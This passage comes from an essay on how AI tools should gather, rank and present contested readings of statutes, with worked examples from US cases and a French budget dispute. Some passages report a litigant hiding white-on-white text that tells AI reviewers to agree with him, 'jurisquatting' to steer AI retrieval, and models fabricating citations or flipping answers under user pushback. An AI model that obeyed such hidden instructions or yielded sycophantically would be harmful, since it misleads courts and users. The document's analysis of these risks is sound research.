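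The harm from a false flag differs enough between the search and the published summary to justify two thresholds. During the search, a false flag wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's or research tool's time, so the detector should flag freely. In the summary, it takes up space and may change what someone does, so a flag should appear there only when a source confirms that lawyers or courts hold the competing readings.

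## Collecting the competing readings and their sources

Confirming a flag means finding out who holds each reading. It isn't enough to report that "courts disagree." A family in Chicago needs to know what the appeals court over Illinois has held and, if they read the summary two years later, whether that ruling still stands. The record for each reading should therefore include its holder, the holder's authority, where that authority applies, and the date of the last check.

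At the end of 2005, the record for the fee provision in *Murphy* would have looked like this:

| | Expert fees included | Expert fees excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Second Circuit, in *Murphy* (2005) | Seventh Circuit, in *T.D. v. LaGrange School District* (2003) |
| Binding in | New York, Connecticut, Vermont | Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin |
| Main support | A congressional committee report | The words "attorneys' fees", which do not mention experts |
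| Result for a winning family | The district pays the expert | The family pays the expert |

Six months later, the Supreme Court rejected the left column's reading nationwide, so an undated record would then have misled readers.

A model can fill in such a table fairly easily when appeals courts have published opinions. This is harder when no court has ruled and the model cannot access what the few people who have studied the question wrote.

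### Two blog posts and a French budget

In late 2026 the French government had no majority in parliament and was considering adopting the 2027 budget by *ordinance*, which requires no vote. Article 47 of the constitution allows this if parliament has not decided on the state budget within 70 days, or on the social security budget within 50. According to *Budget 2027*, an explainer from LCP, a French parliamentary television channel, no government has ever used the power. The government's original bill would take effect without amendments. Deputies could vote the government out of office afterwards, but that would not stop the budget.

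Opponents would therefore need to go to court, but the constitutional scholar Mathieu Carpentier told LCP that even the right court was unknown. The candidates are the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, and the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation. Both already review another kind of ordinance, which the government issues under Article 38 with parliament's permission. Traditionally, the Council of State reviewed such an ordinance until parliament ratified it, and the Constitutional Council did so afterward. In its *Force 5* decision of 2020, the Constitutional Council held that it could review some unratified ordinances too. Emma Rabita, a doctoral researcher at the University of Lille, thinks the episode shows that both institutions want to keep their hold on the protection of fundamental rights. Applying these precedents to a budget ordinance means arguing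 by analogy, because budget ordinances fall under a separate power, Article 47.

Damien Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, a newsletter on law and AI, describes asking AI models that November whether the Council of State has jurisdiction. Little had been written because the problem was so new, and most of it was in paywalled law journals. The main exception was a free blog post by Denys de Béchillon, an eminent constitutional lawyer, who concluded rather directly that the Council does have jurisdiction. The models gave the same answer and relied mainly on de Béchillon's post. One model, accessed through Harvey, a commercial AI product for lawyers, mentioned "contrary views" only later.

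Some models reported that the debate was open, especially when Charlotin asked in French, but they too relied heavily on de Béchillon. In most attempts the models also cited a second free post, whose author favors the Constitutional Council, but they rarely used it for more than background. Charlotin's trials were informal and he gives no counts, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

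Two answers can therefore cite the same two posts and reach different conclusions, with one naming the Council of State and the other calling the question unsettled. A reader who checks the links will find that both posts exist and discuss the right topic, but won't learn from the first answer that one of them contradicts it. Charlotin concludes that it is no longer clear what "well-sourced" means.

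A better check is to compare the draft's conclusions with those of its sources. Before drafting, the model can process each source in a separate call and note its author, conclusion and main reason. Separate notes for the Council of State and the Constitutional Council would record their disagreement before the model commits to an answer. A reviewer can then compare the draft with the notes to see whether it cites a source but leaves out that source's conclusion.

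The French example also suggests that a model should search in the language the law is written in and list the relevant works it could not open. Titles and abstracts are often free even when the articles are not. Readers should know if a summary relies on two blog posts while the main debate is in journals the model did not read.

The courts may never answer the question. *Budget 2027* (Barbarit, 2026), an article for the broadcaster Public Sénat, reported on December 2 that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu was ready to use Article 49.3 instead of an ordinance. That procedure passes a bill without a vote unless deputies bring down the government, and it would leave no ordinance for either court to review. The disagreement between the two readings would remain unresolved, people would have much less reason to write about it, and the free posts could dominate search results for years.

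### Publishing first

Charlotin calls it *jurisquatting* when someone does this deliberately, by being the first to fill a "data void" on a legal question with their own view and expecting AI systems to retrieve it. A data void is a subject on which a search returns very little.

With little effort, an interested party could influence which readings a model finds. Suppose a new statute requires "reasonable" safety testing, and a manufacturer expects to be sued over the word. Its lawyers publish a free, clear explainer arguing that "reasonable" means customary in the industry, and title it with the question people are likely to type. Until someone replies publicly, a model that searches for the provision's meaning will find the manufacturer's position and perhaps nothing else. The page may disclose that the lawyers represent the manufacturer, but Charlotin suspects that such disclosures, written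 for people, work less well on AI readers.

Courts can punish cruder methods of influencing AI. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that a Connecticut judge sanctioned a litigant who had hidden white-on-white text in court filings, telling any AI that reviewed them to agree with him. The manufacturer's explainer contains no hidden text and breaks no such rule. Charlotin thinks the line between a helpful contribution and manipulation may be impossible to find, and a scholar who explains an urgent question to the public for free is doing something useful. Filtering sources for bad faith would therefore not work, but the collector can instead record facts that bear on how far to trust a source.

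Charlotin proposes looking at the interest, timing and status of a source. A lawyer in a pending case has a stake that a scholar writing in the abstract lacks. A post that appears before any debate has more influence than one that joins a crowded field. Status is the least obvious factor because people usually treat it as a reason for trust, but a government agency's FAQ page may tilt the result for models trained to prefer authoritative sources.

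An agency's FAQ is good evidence of how the agency reads the law and will probably treat the people it regulates, but not of whether courts agree. Since *Loper Bright*, US courts usually don't have to adopt the agency's reading. An FAQ also usually hasn't gone through the public comment process behind a formal rule, and the agency can rewrite it quickly. A summary should therefore say "the agency reads the statute to require testing every year", with the date, rather than "the statute requires testing every year", which presents one participant's position as the law. The views of judges or opponents should come from other sources.

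If twelve law firms summarize an agency's FAQ for their clients, a search will return thirteen pages that agree, all based on one source. Whoever collects the readings should trace each page to the document its author relied on and count that document once. A firm counts as a separate holder of the agency's reading only if it examined the statute and reached the same conclusion independently.

### What legal research tools retrieve

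Commercial legal databases avoid part of the problem because they hold court opinions and treatises that the open web lacks. Their AI products use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system searches a collection for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three AI legal research products and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal queries. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The legal products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. These results are from 2024, and vendors have since replaced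 the underlying models.

The reasons Magesh and colleagues give for the errors are less tied to 2024, and they apply directly to conflicts between appeals courts. Most retrieval systems pick documents by how closely their text resembles the question, but the rule that applies depends on place and date, which similarity of wording does not capture. In 2005, a search about expert fees under the special education statute could have returned both the Second Circuit's opinion and the Seventh's, since both discuss the same phrase and the same kind of bill. The system could not have determined from that similarity which opinion governed a family in Chicago. If it returned only the top few results, it might have missed one side of the conflict.

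Magesh and colleagues add that a model may have been trained on far more text about a general rule than about its exception, and may follow its training over the documents it is given. A new or indeterminate question, such as the one about the French budget, may have no definitive answer in any set of documents. A system built to find the passage that answers a question will still tend to return a passage as the answer.

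The search therefore has to include place and date. For a U.S. federal statute, the model can run the same query once for each court of appeals and record "no ruling found" where it finds nothing. This takes thirteen searches instead of one, but it shows whether two courts disagree or only one has ruled.

### How the telling of an argument moves a model

A model can collect every competing reading and still weigh them unevenly. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much a model's view of a hard legal question depends on who argues it. The study used 15 cases in which appeals judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model setups then acted as judges. Each saw the facts, the legal issue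 and one argument per side, written by different advocates, and named a winner.

Every advocate appeared at random on either side of every case. If the writing made no difference, each would win about half the time against any other. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from that. Where two advocates met *n* times and won *m₁* and *m₂* of those trials, a judge's persuadability for the pair is

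p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials scores 0.25, the distance between its win rate and 50%. Averaged over all pairs, this distance ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the judge, so the more persuasive advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average, with identical facts and law. In the most unequal pair, it won between 63% and 91% of the time.

Better arguments should win more often, but there is little evidence that the winning advocates in these figures argued better. Two law graduates compared pairs of the arguments and agreed on only 100 of 180. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, as the model judges consistently did. The substance of the arguments did have some effect. When Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself, with one copy given a summary of the arguments from the real case, that copy won more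 often in all eight match-ups, though only 51% to 68% of the time. This is a modest reason to collect the parties' actual arguments instead of having a model generate them.

The order of the arguments also mattered. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the two sides swapped, and the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them, depending on the setup. Some of these changes come from ordinary variation between repeated calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time when it saw no arguments, so two of its runs could differ up to 15% of the time by chance, which may explain its 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer up to 97% of the time, so chance would explain changes in only about 6% of trials, but swapping the order changed the winner in 18%. No single correction would work for every model, because three setups significantly favored the side they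 read first and five favored the side they read second.

In a further test, the closest match to the French budget, the judges heard only one side. Each first decided the case without arguments, then received GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result in a fresh prompt. The large proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1) changed their answer in 7% to 19% of trials, and the smaller or openly available ones in 29% to 93%. A version of GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had seemed the hardest to persuade when it heard both sides, but here it switched 82% of the time. Suttle and Lillis infer that it had looked steady only because it could not tell a strong argument from a weak one.

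Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its answer much more often when a user made the same argument in reply to its first answer, doing so in 55% to 66% of trials. People who collect readings by debating with a chatbot may therefore end up recording their own opinion. The study used only 15 cases, and newer models have replaced most of the ones it tested, but the precautions take little effort. The model should take notes on each side in a fresh prompt, at equal length and in the same plain format. If it has to compare the sides, it should do so in both orders. It does not need to name a winner at this stage.

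Arguments that rested mainly on the text also won more often than those that rested mainly on purpose, a result that bears on American disputes about method. Suttle and Lillis caution that advocates may turn to purpose when they have nothing better. But if the models are simply biased toward textual arguments, a model that drops readings it rates as unpersuasive will omit readings like Justice Breyer's more often than readings like Justice Alito's. It should therefore use some other criterion to decide which readings to keep.

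### Admitting a reading

A thorough search returns holdings, dissents, agency pages, blog posts and some arguments that a model made up. The made-up arguments appear because a model asked for the best case for a second reading will produce one whether or not any lawyer believes it. The four rules proposed here can sort this material without requiring a judgment about which reading is best.

Every reading must be traceable to a named court, judge, agency, scholar or party, and to a passage that readers can open and check. A plausible name is not enough. Magesh and colleagues show Ask Practical Law AI accepting a user's false premise about Justice Ginsburg's position on same-sex marriage and adding more false information, although she had joined the decision that legalized same-sex marriage. This rule removes invented readings, but it also leaves no readings to report for new laws that nobody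 has written about. For those laws, the summary can say that no court has ruled on what "reasonable" means, without making up two camps.

The holder must also tie the reading to the text. The record should quote the words at issue, and a simple program can check the quotation against the official version. This check also catches invented provisions, such as the nonexistent statutory provision from GPT-4 and the nonexistent paragraph of the bankruptcy rules from Westlaw's tool that Magesh and colleagues report. The rule should not require the *most natural* meaning of the words, because that would exclude most purposivist readings before anyone had weighed them. In *Murphy*, Justice Breyer offered a reading of "costs" while conceding that it was not the most natural one. Where an exception comes from outside the text, as in *Kirby*, the record should name the outside rule.

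Two readings count as separate only if they would lead to different results in at least one realistic case. Otherwise they are one reading with two sets of reasons, and listing them separately falsely inflates one side. Justice Alito relied on the wording of the fee provision and also on a principle that Congress must give states clear notice of conditions on federal money. Someone could mistakenly count these as two readings against Justice Breyer's one, but a family seeking reimbursement for an expert's bill loses under both. The French readings are clearly distinct, because a challenge filed in one court would succeed or fail on jurisdiction depending on which reading is right.

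Finally, a reading qualifies only if no court or legislature with authority over the place in question has rejected it. Lexis+ AI broke this rule when it gave the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current after the Supreme Court had overruled it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Searching for "overruled" will miss some rejected readings. No court overruled Justice Breyer's dissent in *Murphy*, since a dissent has no legal force, but the majority rejected its reading, so a summary written today should not present both readings as still open. Rejection by a court without authority over the place does not count, so the Seventh Circuit's 2003 ruling left the opposite reading available in New York.

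The collector should keep the rejected readings on file, with the date and the decision that excluded them, and check them again when a higher court takes up the question. Lower courts had rejected the individual-right reading of the Second Amendment for decades before the Supreme Court adopted it in *Heller*.

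## Choosing whether to state one reading, rank several or list them

A summary written from the 2005 record for *Murphy* could have stated one reading: "Parents who win still pay for their own experts." It could have listed both: "Some courts make the school district pay for the parents' experts, and others do not." Or it could have ranked them by telling a family in Chicago that the appeals court covering Illinois has rejected reimbursement, although the one covering New York allows it.

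The ranked version looks best here because the writer knows where the family lives and can rank the readings by the authority of the courts, an order that anyone can check. Often the writer doesn't know the location, has no such order to use, or both.

### Stating one reading

People usually read about a law because they have to do something. Parents must decide whether to hire an expert before they know if they will win, and a list of readings leaves them to resolve a question on which two federal appeals courts disagreed, even though the writer has at least collected the sources. Courts also assume that a statute has a correct reading, which the Supreme Court in *Loper Bright* called its "single, best meaning".

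A list can also mislead readers by giving two readings equal space, which suggests that they are equally strong even if eight appeals courts hold one and a single dissenting judge holds the other. Presenting a weak or abandoned reading as the equal of a strong one is called *false balance*. A tenant who reads that "courts disagree" about deposits may drop a claim that nearly every court would uphold.

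Some judges and scholars go further and ask a model to help find the best meaning. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) examine two opinions that drew attention to this practice, both by Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline for a family, and a girl later got hurt on it. Snell's insurance covered "landscaping", but the insurer denied that the trampoline qualified. After, by his account, "hours and hours (and hours)" of work on the word, Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered that installing such a trampoline can be part of landscaping. Google's Bard gave a more equivocal answer. Newsom had at first thought it ludicrous to consult chatbots, but his final view on doing so was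 "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the defendant pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery that lasted about a minute. The federal sentencing guidelines called for a harsher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom asked GPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The wording varied, but the answers consistently involved human touch or a tangible object.

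Newsom argued that the models learn from ordinary language, take account of context and are easy for anyone to use. He also thought that judges who disclosed their research would find it harder to shop for a convenient answer among chatbots than among dictionaries. *Generative Interpretation* (2024), by David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, proposes using models to find ordinary meaning, measure ambiguity and fill gaps in contracts. Defenders of such methods, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarize them, say a model may come closer than a judge's intuition to most readers' understanding, and may be more consistent and cheaper.

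The defenders of using models to find ordinary meaning don't go so far as to say that a summarizer could let the model pick one reading and state only that. Newsom thought models were best used like dictionaries, to show how people normally use a word, and not to decide whether the word fits a particular set of facts. Hoffman and Arbel want models to measure ambiguity, which would be pointless if every text had one obvious reading.

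In a reply subtitled "Don't Take Their Word for It", Waldon and colleagues argue that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal text means. Their first reason is how the models are trained. A developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then on sample instructions and responses, and then on ratings of which responses people prefer. None of these stages involves counting how people use "landscaping" and reporting the result. When someone asks about a word, the model's answer partly imitates what people online have written about language, and some of that is wrong. For example, one forum user claims that "any" should always take a singular noun, but "I have not eaten any blueberries" is correct.

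A model's statements about language can also conflict with its own predictions. Waldon and colleagues cite experiments by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy (2023) in which models generally gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", but could contradict those probabilities when asked whether a sentence was good English. Similarly, a model might give the phrase "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment" a very low probability and still answer yes to Newsom's question. This example is hypothetical, and models have improved since 2023, but a judge who sees only the answer can't tell whether it reflects how people use the word "landscaping".

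Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. It gave a plain yes 68 times, said 18 times that the work could count as "landscaping" though not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that it could count under certain conditions. At those rates, a judge who asked once would have a 68% chance of seeing only a plain yes, and asking ten times would reduce that chance to about 2%. When Lee and Egbert told ChatGPT that its yes was incorrect and repeated the original question, it replied that landscaping typically does not include such a trampoline.

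Waldon and colleagues found in tests that subtle changes to a judge's prompt, including some the judge might not notice making, could produce opposite answers. The developer's hidden instructions, the user's earlier chats and random sampling also affect the output. Another court may therefore be unable to reproduce an answer even if the judge discloses the exact prompt.

*Snell* also shows the danger of asking about a word on its own. The majority relied on Snell's insurance application, where he had answered "no" to a question about building or installing recreational or playground equipment. Under Alabama law, courts read a policy together with an application that forms part of it. A summary that explained "landscaping" well could still have left out the answer that decided the case.

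These objections apply to a reading the model has picked. They are much weaker against a summary that states only the reading a court with authority has adopted, because the court made the choice and readers can look up its decision.

Where no court has ruled, stating only one reading can lead people to a bad decision, even if that reading is the likelier one. Suppose the expert in *Murphy* charges $5,000. The family expects to win either way, but thinks the expert would get their child a better program, which is worth $4,000 to them. If they read only that parents pay for their own experts, which has about a 70% chance of being right, they will not hire one. If they learn that the question is open and that they have about a 30% chance of reimbursement, their expected cost falls to $3,500 and hiring makes sense.

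### Listing without an order

The argument for an unranked list begins with who has the authority to interpret a statute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues define ambiguity collapse as a model choosing one meaning of a contested word and bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people ordinarily settle it. Courts choose one meaning every day, so the choice alone doesn't meet the definition. A model's choice may come from ratings that its developer collected to make its answers more pleasing, and no voter or court gave the developer power over the statute.

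Stating only the most popular reading does more harm when many people rely on the same model. Suppose 60 of 100 lawyers favor one reading of a tax rule and 40 favor another. If clients choose lawyers at random, some will hear each reading, and the disagreement will become apparent when clients talk to or sue each other. If they all instead ask a model that always gives the more popular reading, they will hear only that one. The minority reading may then disappear even though no court has rejected it.

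Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe several other harms, some of which are closely relevant to legal summaries. One is that an answer can hide that a case is borderline. They cite research by Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky on the US tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant, an automated system in which taxpayers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer may rely on the result and learn only later that courts disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this taxpayer may need a short explanation of why the case could be decided either way.

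They use the term *normative smuggling* for an answer that looks neutral but replaces the user's reasons with the model's criteria. The summary of *Murphy* that mentioned only "lawyers' fees" is an example because it doesn't indicate that another judge would weigh the statute's purpose more heavily.

An early choice of reading can also become entrenched through reuse. For example, an official might copy a model's summary into a leaflet, an advice website might copy the leaflet, and another model might then retrieve the website. Precedent has a similar effect in court, but judges can limit it by ruling narrowly or by using doctrines such as ripeness to postpone a question that has come too early. A summarizer can avoid settling a question too early only by saying that it is open.

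Legislatures sometimes leave a question open on purpose so that groups with different aims can support the same text. If a model presents one reading as settled, its summary favors some of those groups over others.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and they object only when the choice causes one of the harms they describe. A summary of a settled rule causes few of those harms. Their argument supports disclosing unresolved disputes but not attaching alternatives to every sentence.

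An unranked list is also not fully neutral, because the writer has to choose which readings to include and which to put first. A model that compares the readings may favor one because of its position, as Suttle and Lillis found when they swapped the order of arguments. The writer can reduce this problem by ordering the readings according to a visible rule, such as the date of each ruling.

Leaving out what the writer knows about each reading's weight is a bigger fault, as it would have been to tell the Chicago family only that "courts disagree." An unranked list is fair only when the writer has no reliable information about which reading carries more weight for this reader.

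Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a control that lets people switch between the model's best guess and the alternatives. This could work well in a chat window, but people who don't know of a dispute have little reason to use the control, and a printed leaflet can't have one. The version that everyone sees therefore has to include a notice that a dispute exists.

### Ranking on a basis that readers can check

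A ranking keeps all the readings and helps people decide which to take most seriously. It also makes a claim of its own, because putting a reading first suggests that it is better in some respect, and readers can't evaluate the claim unless the writer says in what respect. Four possible bases would have produced different orders for *Deleon* in 2024, for a reader in Florida who wanted to know whether pointing a gun counts as physical restraint:

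| Basis for the order | Reading that comes first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Pointing a gun is enough, under Eleventh Circuit precedent | Gives no order among courts of equal rank |
| Predicted outcome | The same before a three-judge panel, uncertain before the full court | Models predict close cases poorly |
| Expert support | Unclear, though two judges on the panel thought the issue ripe for the full court | Depends on whose views the writer can find |
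| The model's own judgment | Probably that restraint needs touch or a physical object | Can change with the prompt |

Ranking readings by legal authority is the easiest approach to defend, because anyone can check which court ruled, when, and where the ruling applies, and an editor can correct a wrong order. The order still depends on the reader's position and the date. Eleventh Circuit precedent bound the panel in *Deleon*, but the full court could have overruled it, and the Supreme Court never had to follow it. The US Sentencing Commission later rewrote the guideline to require physical contact or confinement, effective November 2025, so a summary that kept the 2024 order would now mislead a defendant.

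When equal courts in different places disagree, as the Second and Seventh Circuits did in 2005, a national summary can't rank their readings by authority and can only state where each one applies. Where no court has ruled, as with the French budget, authority provides no basis for ordering the readings.

On split decisions, the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested in 2025 matched the real court only about half the time, so a model should not rank readings by *predicted outcome* until its developer has shown that it does better on cases it could not have seen in training. A newer system with the full record of a case may do better. Ranking by predicted outcome appeals to people planning a lawsuit, and Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1897 that the law, for practical purposes, is a prediction of what courts will do. A summary can still report a named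 lawyer's forecast as that lawyer's opinion.

Expert support is hard to count because a search may miss most of the experts, as in the French budget dispute. Agreement may also end, as the lower courts' consensus on the Second Amendment did with *Heller*. Readers can check a claim about "most of the nine appeals courts to rule on this" but not one about "most experts."

Another possible basis is the view of ordinary speakers. At oral argument in *Facebook v. Duguid*, a case about automated phone calls, Chief Justice Roberts asked whether the most useful way to settle a statute's natural meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Justice Gorsuch's dissent in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) referred to such a survey. A real poll has the advantage over a chatbot of showing how large the majority is. But if 60 of 100 people choose a reading, that shows only that the reading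 is more common. A judge who gives more weight to purpose may accept the poll and still prefer the other reading.

The model's own judgment is the weakest basis for ranking readings. It has the problems that Waldon and colleagues identify and the preference for textual arguments that Suttle and Lillis observed. Waldon and colleagues do see a role for models as "dialectical partners" that help judges find arguments they have overlooked. A summarizer can likewise use a model to help collect readings, because a person can trace any new argument to a source, but a ranking based on the model's preference cannot be checked this way.

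A reasonable rule is to rank readings by legal authority when some have more than others, group them by jurisdiction when courts of equal rank disagree, and otherwise leave them unranked and say so. The summary should state which basis it used, even if only in a phrase such as "the highest court to rule so far".

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave that bear on this choice. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should describe the significant views on a disputed topic, explain how much support each has and give each attention in proportion to that support, which comes close to ranking by expert support. The model should also express uncertainty when that uncertainty could affect what the user does. OpenAI ranks the possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right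 answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

That order suits questions with an answer key, but nobody can yet say which answers about a contested text are right. In December 2005, a Connecticut family could have been told, confidently and correctly, that the district would pay for their expert. Six months later that answer was wrong, and a hedged answer would have served them better.

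Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for balanced information on truly contested questions, without false balance, and for reticence about the model's own opinions on divisive political issues. The reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Disputes about legal meaning fit this only in part. Textualists and purposivists do differ over values, such as how much freedom judges should have, but a court can settle their dispute over a particular statute, which it can't do for a dispute about ethics.

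Neither document gives a rule for the hardest parts of the choice: how to weigh one binding decision against many scholars who think it wrong, and what to do when the summary has room for only one sentence. Whoever builds the summarizer therefore needs to put those rules in the task instructions rather than assume the model's general training supplies them.

### Four kinds of reader

A model's preference for one reading could do the most damage when the reader is a judge about to decide the question, because the judge's ruling may become the law. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines on judges' use of generative AI in September, some months after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist. Judges may use generative AI to rephrase or translate text they have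 already written, or to locate information within specified sources. They may not use it as a source of legal authority or reasoning, and they should not use it at all when in doubt.

Under rules like Quebec's, the safest output for a judge is a list of readings with links to the passages where judges adopted them. Such a list resembles a tool for locating information, whereas choosing the best reading is much closer to legal reasoning, even if the result is called a summary.

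Other courts allow more. Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria* reports that the court lets judges and staff use approved tools to produce summaries and chronologies, but not as a substitute for reading or listening to the evidence and submissions. In a Canadian Lawyer survey, one court said its law clerks may use the AI-generated summaries on CanLII, a free database of Canadian law, to orient themselves in a case, but may not cite them directly.

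The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, has moved from caution about AI toward encouraging its use. The first edition of its *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) opens with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the second edition, released on October 20, encourages judges to use AI in ways that fit judicial principles. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

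Under the new edition, individual judges will not usually have to disclose that they used AI, just as they do not usually disclose a law clerk's help. Courts, however, must be open about which tools they use and how they oversee them. A one-sided summary is riskier when the judge doesn't disclose using AI. If the summary gives only one meaning of a disputed phrase, the party who favors the other meaning may never learn that it was left out, and so can't object.

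Guidelines like these limit what judges may do with a summary, but give the summary's designer less help in deciding what to include. Dmitry Shniger, a lawyer interviewed for Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), criticizes the Quebec framework for listing prohibitions without explaining how judges should use the technology.

A practicing lawyer needs the same readings as a judge but benefits from having them ranked. Someone advising a client in Florida in 2024 had to know which reading bound the trial court and which one to preserve for appeal. American ethics rules also generally require lawyers to tell the court about binding authority against their client if the other side has not mentioned it, so a summary that leaves out adverse rulings can lead a lawyer to break those rules.

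Officials often cannot choose which reading to apply. A caseworker processing a claim today will normally follow the agency's instructions, so a list of five scholarly views is of little use. The summary should give the agency's reading first, labeled as the agency's, and then any conflicting court ruling that applies in the official's area. Without the ruling, the official may keep refusing a benefit that local courts have ordered the agency to pay.

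Members of the public are the least able to judge between readings and the most likely to act on the summary alone. They need to know which result applies to them. When that is unsettled, it often helps to describe a course of action that works under either reading. If a manufacturer can't tell whether "reasonable" safety testing means the industry's custom or something stricter, meeting the stricter standard satisfies both. The summary should present this as advice about risk, not as a claim that the law requires stricter testing.

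When a law gives people a right, the cautious advice is usually to preserve a possible claim or benefit, for instance by filing before a deadline or saving the expert's invoice. The traveler with a claim against airport screeners in *Leuthauser* would lose it by assuming the less favorable reading and doing nothing.

### A table for choosing

The writer should first consider how settled the interpretation is, then whether the readings lead to different results for this reader. If they don't, the summary can leave out the dispute. If they do, the reader's role and stakes determine how to present the readings. The writer should consider length last, because limited space can justify leaving out the arguments for each reading but not the fact that a dispute exists. "Whether winning parents can recover expert fees depends on the state" is only four words longer than "Parents who win can recover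 their costs".

When the reader is unknown, the writer should assume a member of the public with a lot at stake, because a family given a summary meant for lawyers may not understand which reading applies to them, while a lawyer given the public version loses only a little time. If a case fits more than one row, the rows for officials and judges take priority.

| State of the question | Effect on this reader | Reader and stakes | Form | If there is room for one sentence |
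|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled everywhere the summary covers | One result | Anyone | State one reading, with its source and date | Give the reading |
| Settled where the reader is, but courts elsewhere disagree | Result depends on place | Public or lawyer | State the local reading, then report the split | Give the local reading and name the place |
| Contested | Same result under every reading | Anyone | State the result without the readings | Give the result |
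| Contested, with sources of unequal authority | Different results | Public or lawyer | Rank by authority and say so | Give the leading reading and say that others disagree |
| Contested, with equal authority or none | Different results, low stakes | Public or lawyer | List the readings and their holders, unranked | Say that the question is open |
| Contested, with equal authority or none | Different results, high stakes | Public or lawyer | List them unranked, with the risk of acting on each | Say that the question is open and that the reader should get advice before acting |
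| Contested | Different results | Official who must act now | Give the agency's reading, labeled, then any conflicting rulings | Give the agency's reading and say that it is disputed |
| Contested | Different results | Judge deciding the question | List the readings with equal space and links to the passages | Name the issue and point to the sources |

The sixth row would have applied to French deputies who wanted to challenge a budget ordinance in November 2026. No court had ruled, and a challenge in the wrong court could fail. The summary should have named the Council of State and the Constitutional Council as the possible courts, with a source for each, and warned the deputies to get advice before filing. Denys de Béchillon's eminence would be a reason to attribute one reading to him by name, but not to put that reading first.

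## Saying how confident a reading deserves to be

People who learn that a question is open usually want to know how open it is. The family in the *Murphy* example could decide whether to hire a $5,000 expert only because they had an estimate, a 30% chance that the school district would reimburse them. A language model will give such a number on request, but it may be estimating something other than the chance of reimbursement.

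Confidence in factual answers is easy to define and check. Suppose a model names the year each of 100 statutes passed and gives every answer 90% confidence. If an editor looks up the years and finds that about 90 answers are right, the model has good *confidence calibration*, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The editor can't repeat this exercise with 100 claims about what contested provisions mean, because no reference book lists the right answers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing a kind of contract question where there is consensus that the aim of interpretation is to find the term the parties would have written. The researchers could therefore identify correct answers, and they found that lawyers and interpretive methods could recover them accurately. This is seldom possible with statutes. Justices Alito and Breyer disagreed in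 *Murphy* partly about what a judge should be looking for, so an answer key that satisfied one would not have satisfied the other.

### What "70% likely" can mean

Suppose a writer summarizing the law in 2005 had called it "70% likely" that parents must pay for their own experts. The figure could have been the estimated chance that the Supreme Court would adopt this reading, the share of legal experts who held it, or the writer's *credence*, a personal degree of belief that it was the best reading.

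The share of judges who favor a reading can differ a lot from the chance that a majority of the Supreme Court favors it. If 70% of all judges favor a reading, and the nine justices are like nine judges picked at random who decide independently, the chance that at least five of them favor it is about 90%. Real justices influence each other, and if all nine always voted the same way, the chance would be only 70%. In either case, the reading could still be worse than the alternative.

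People who have to act usually need a forecast of what the courts will do. In *The Path of the Law*, Holmes asked his audience to look at the law as a bad man would, someone who ignores morality but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man wants to know how the courts are likely to rule, and Holmes said that "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" were all he meant by the law. The family in *Murphy* needed the same information, though their motives were better.

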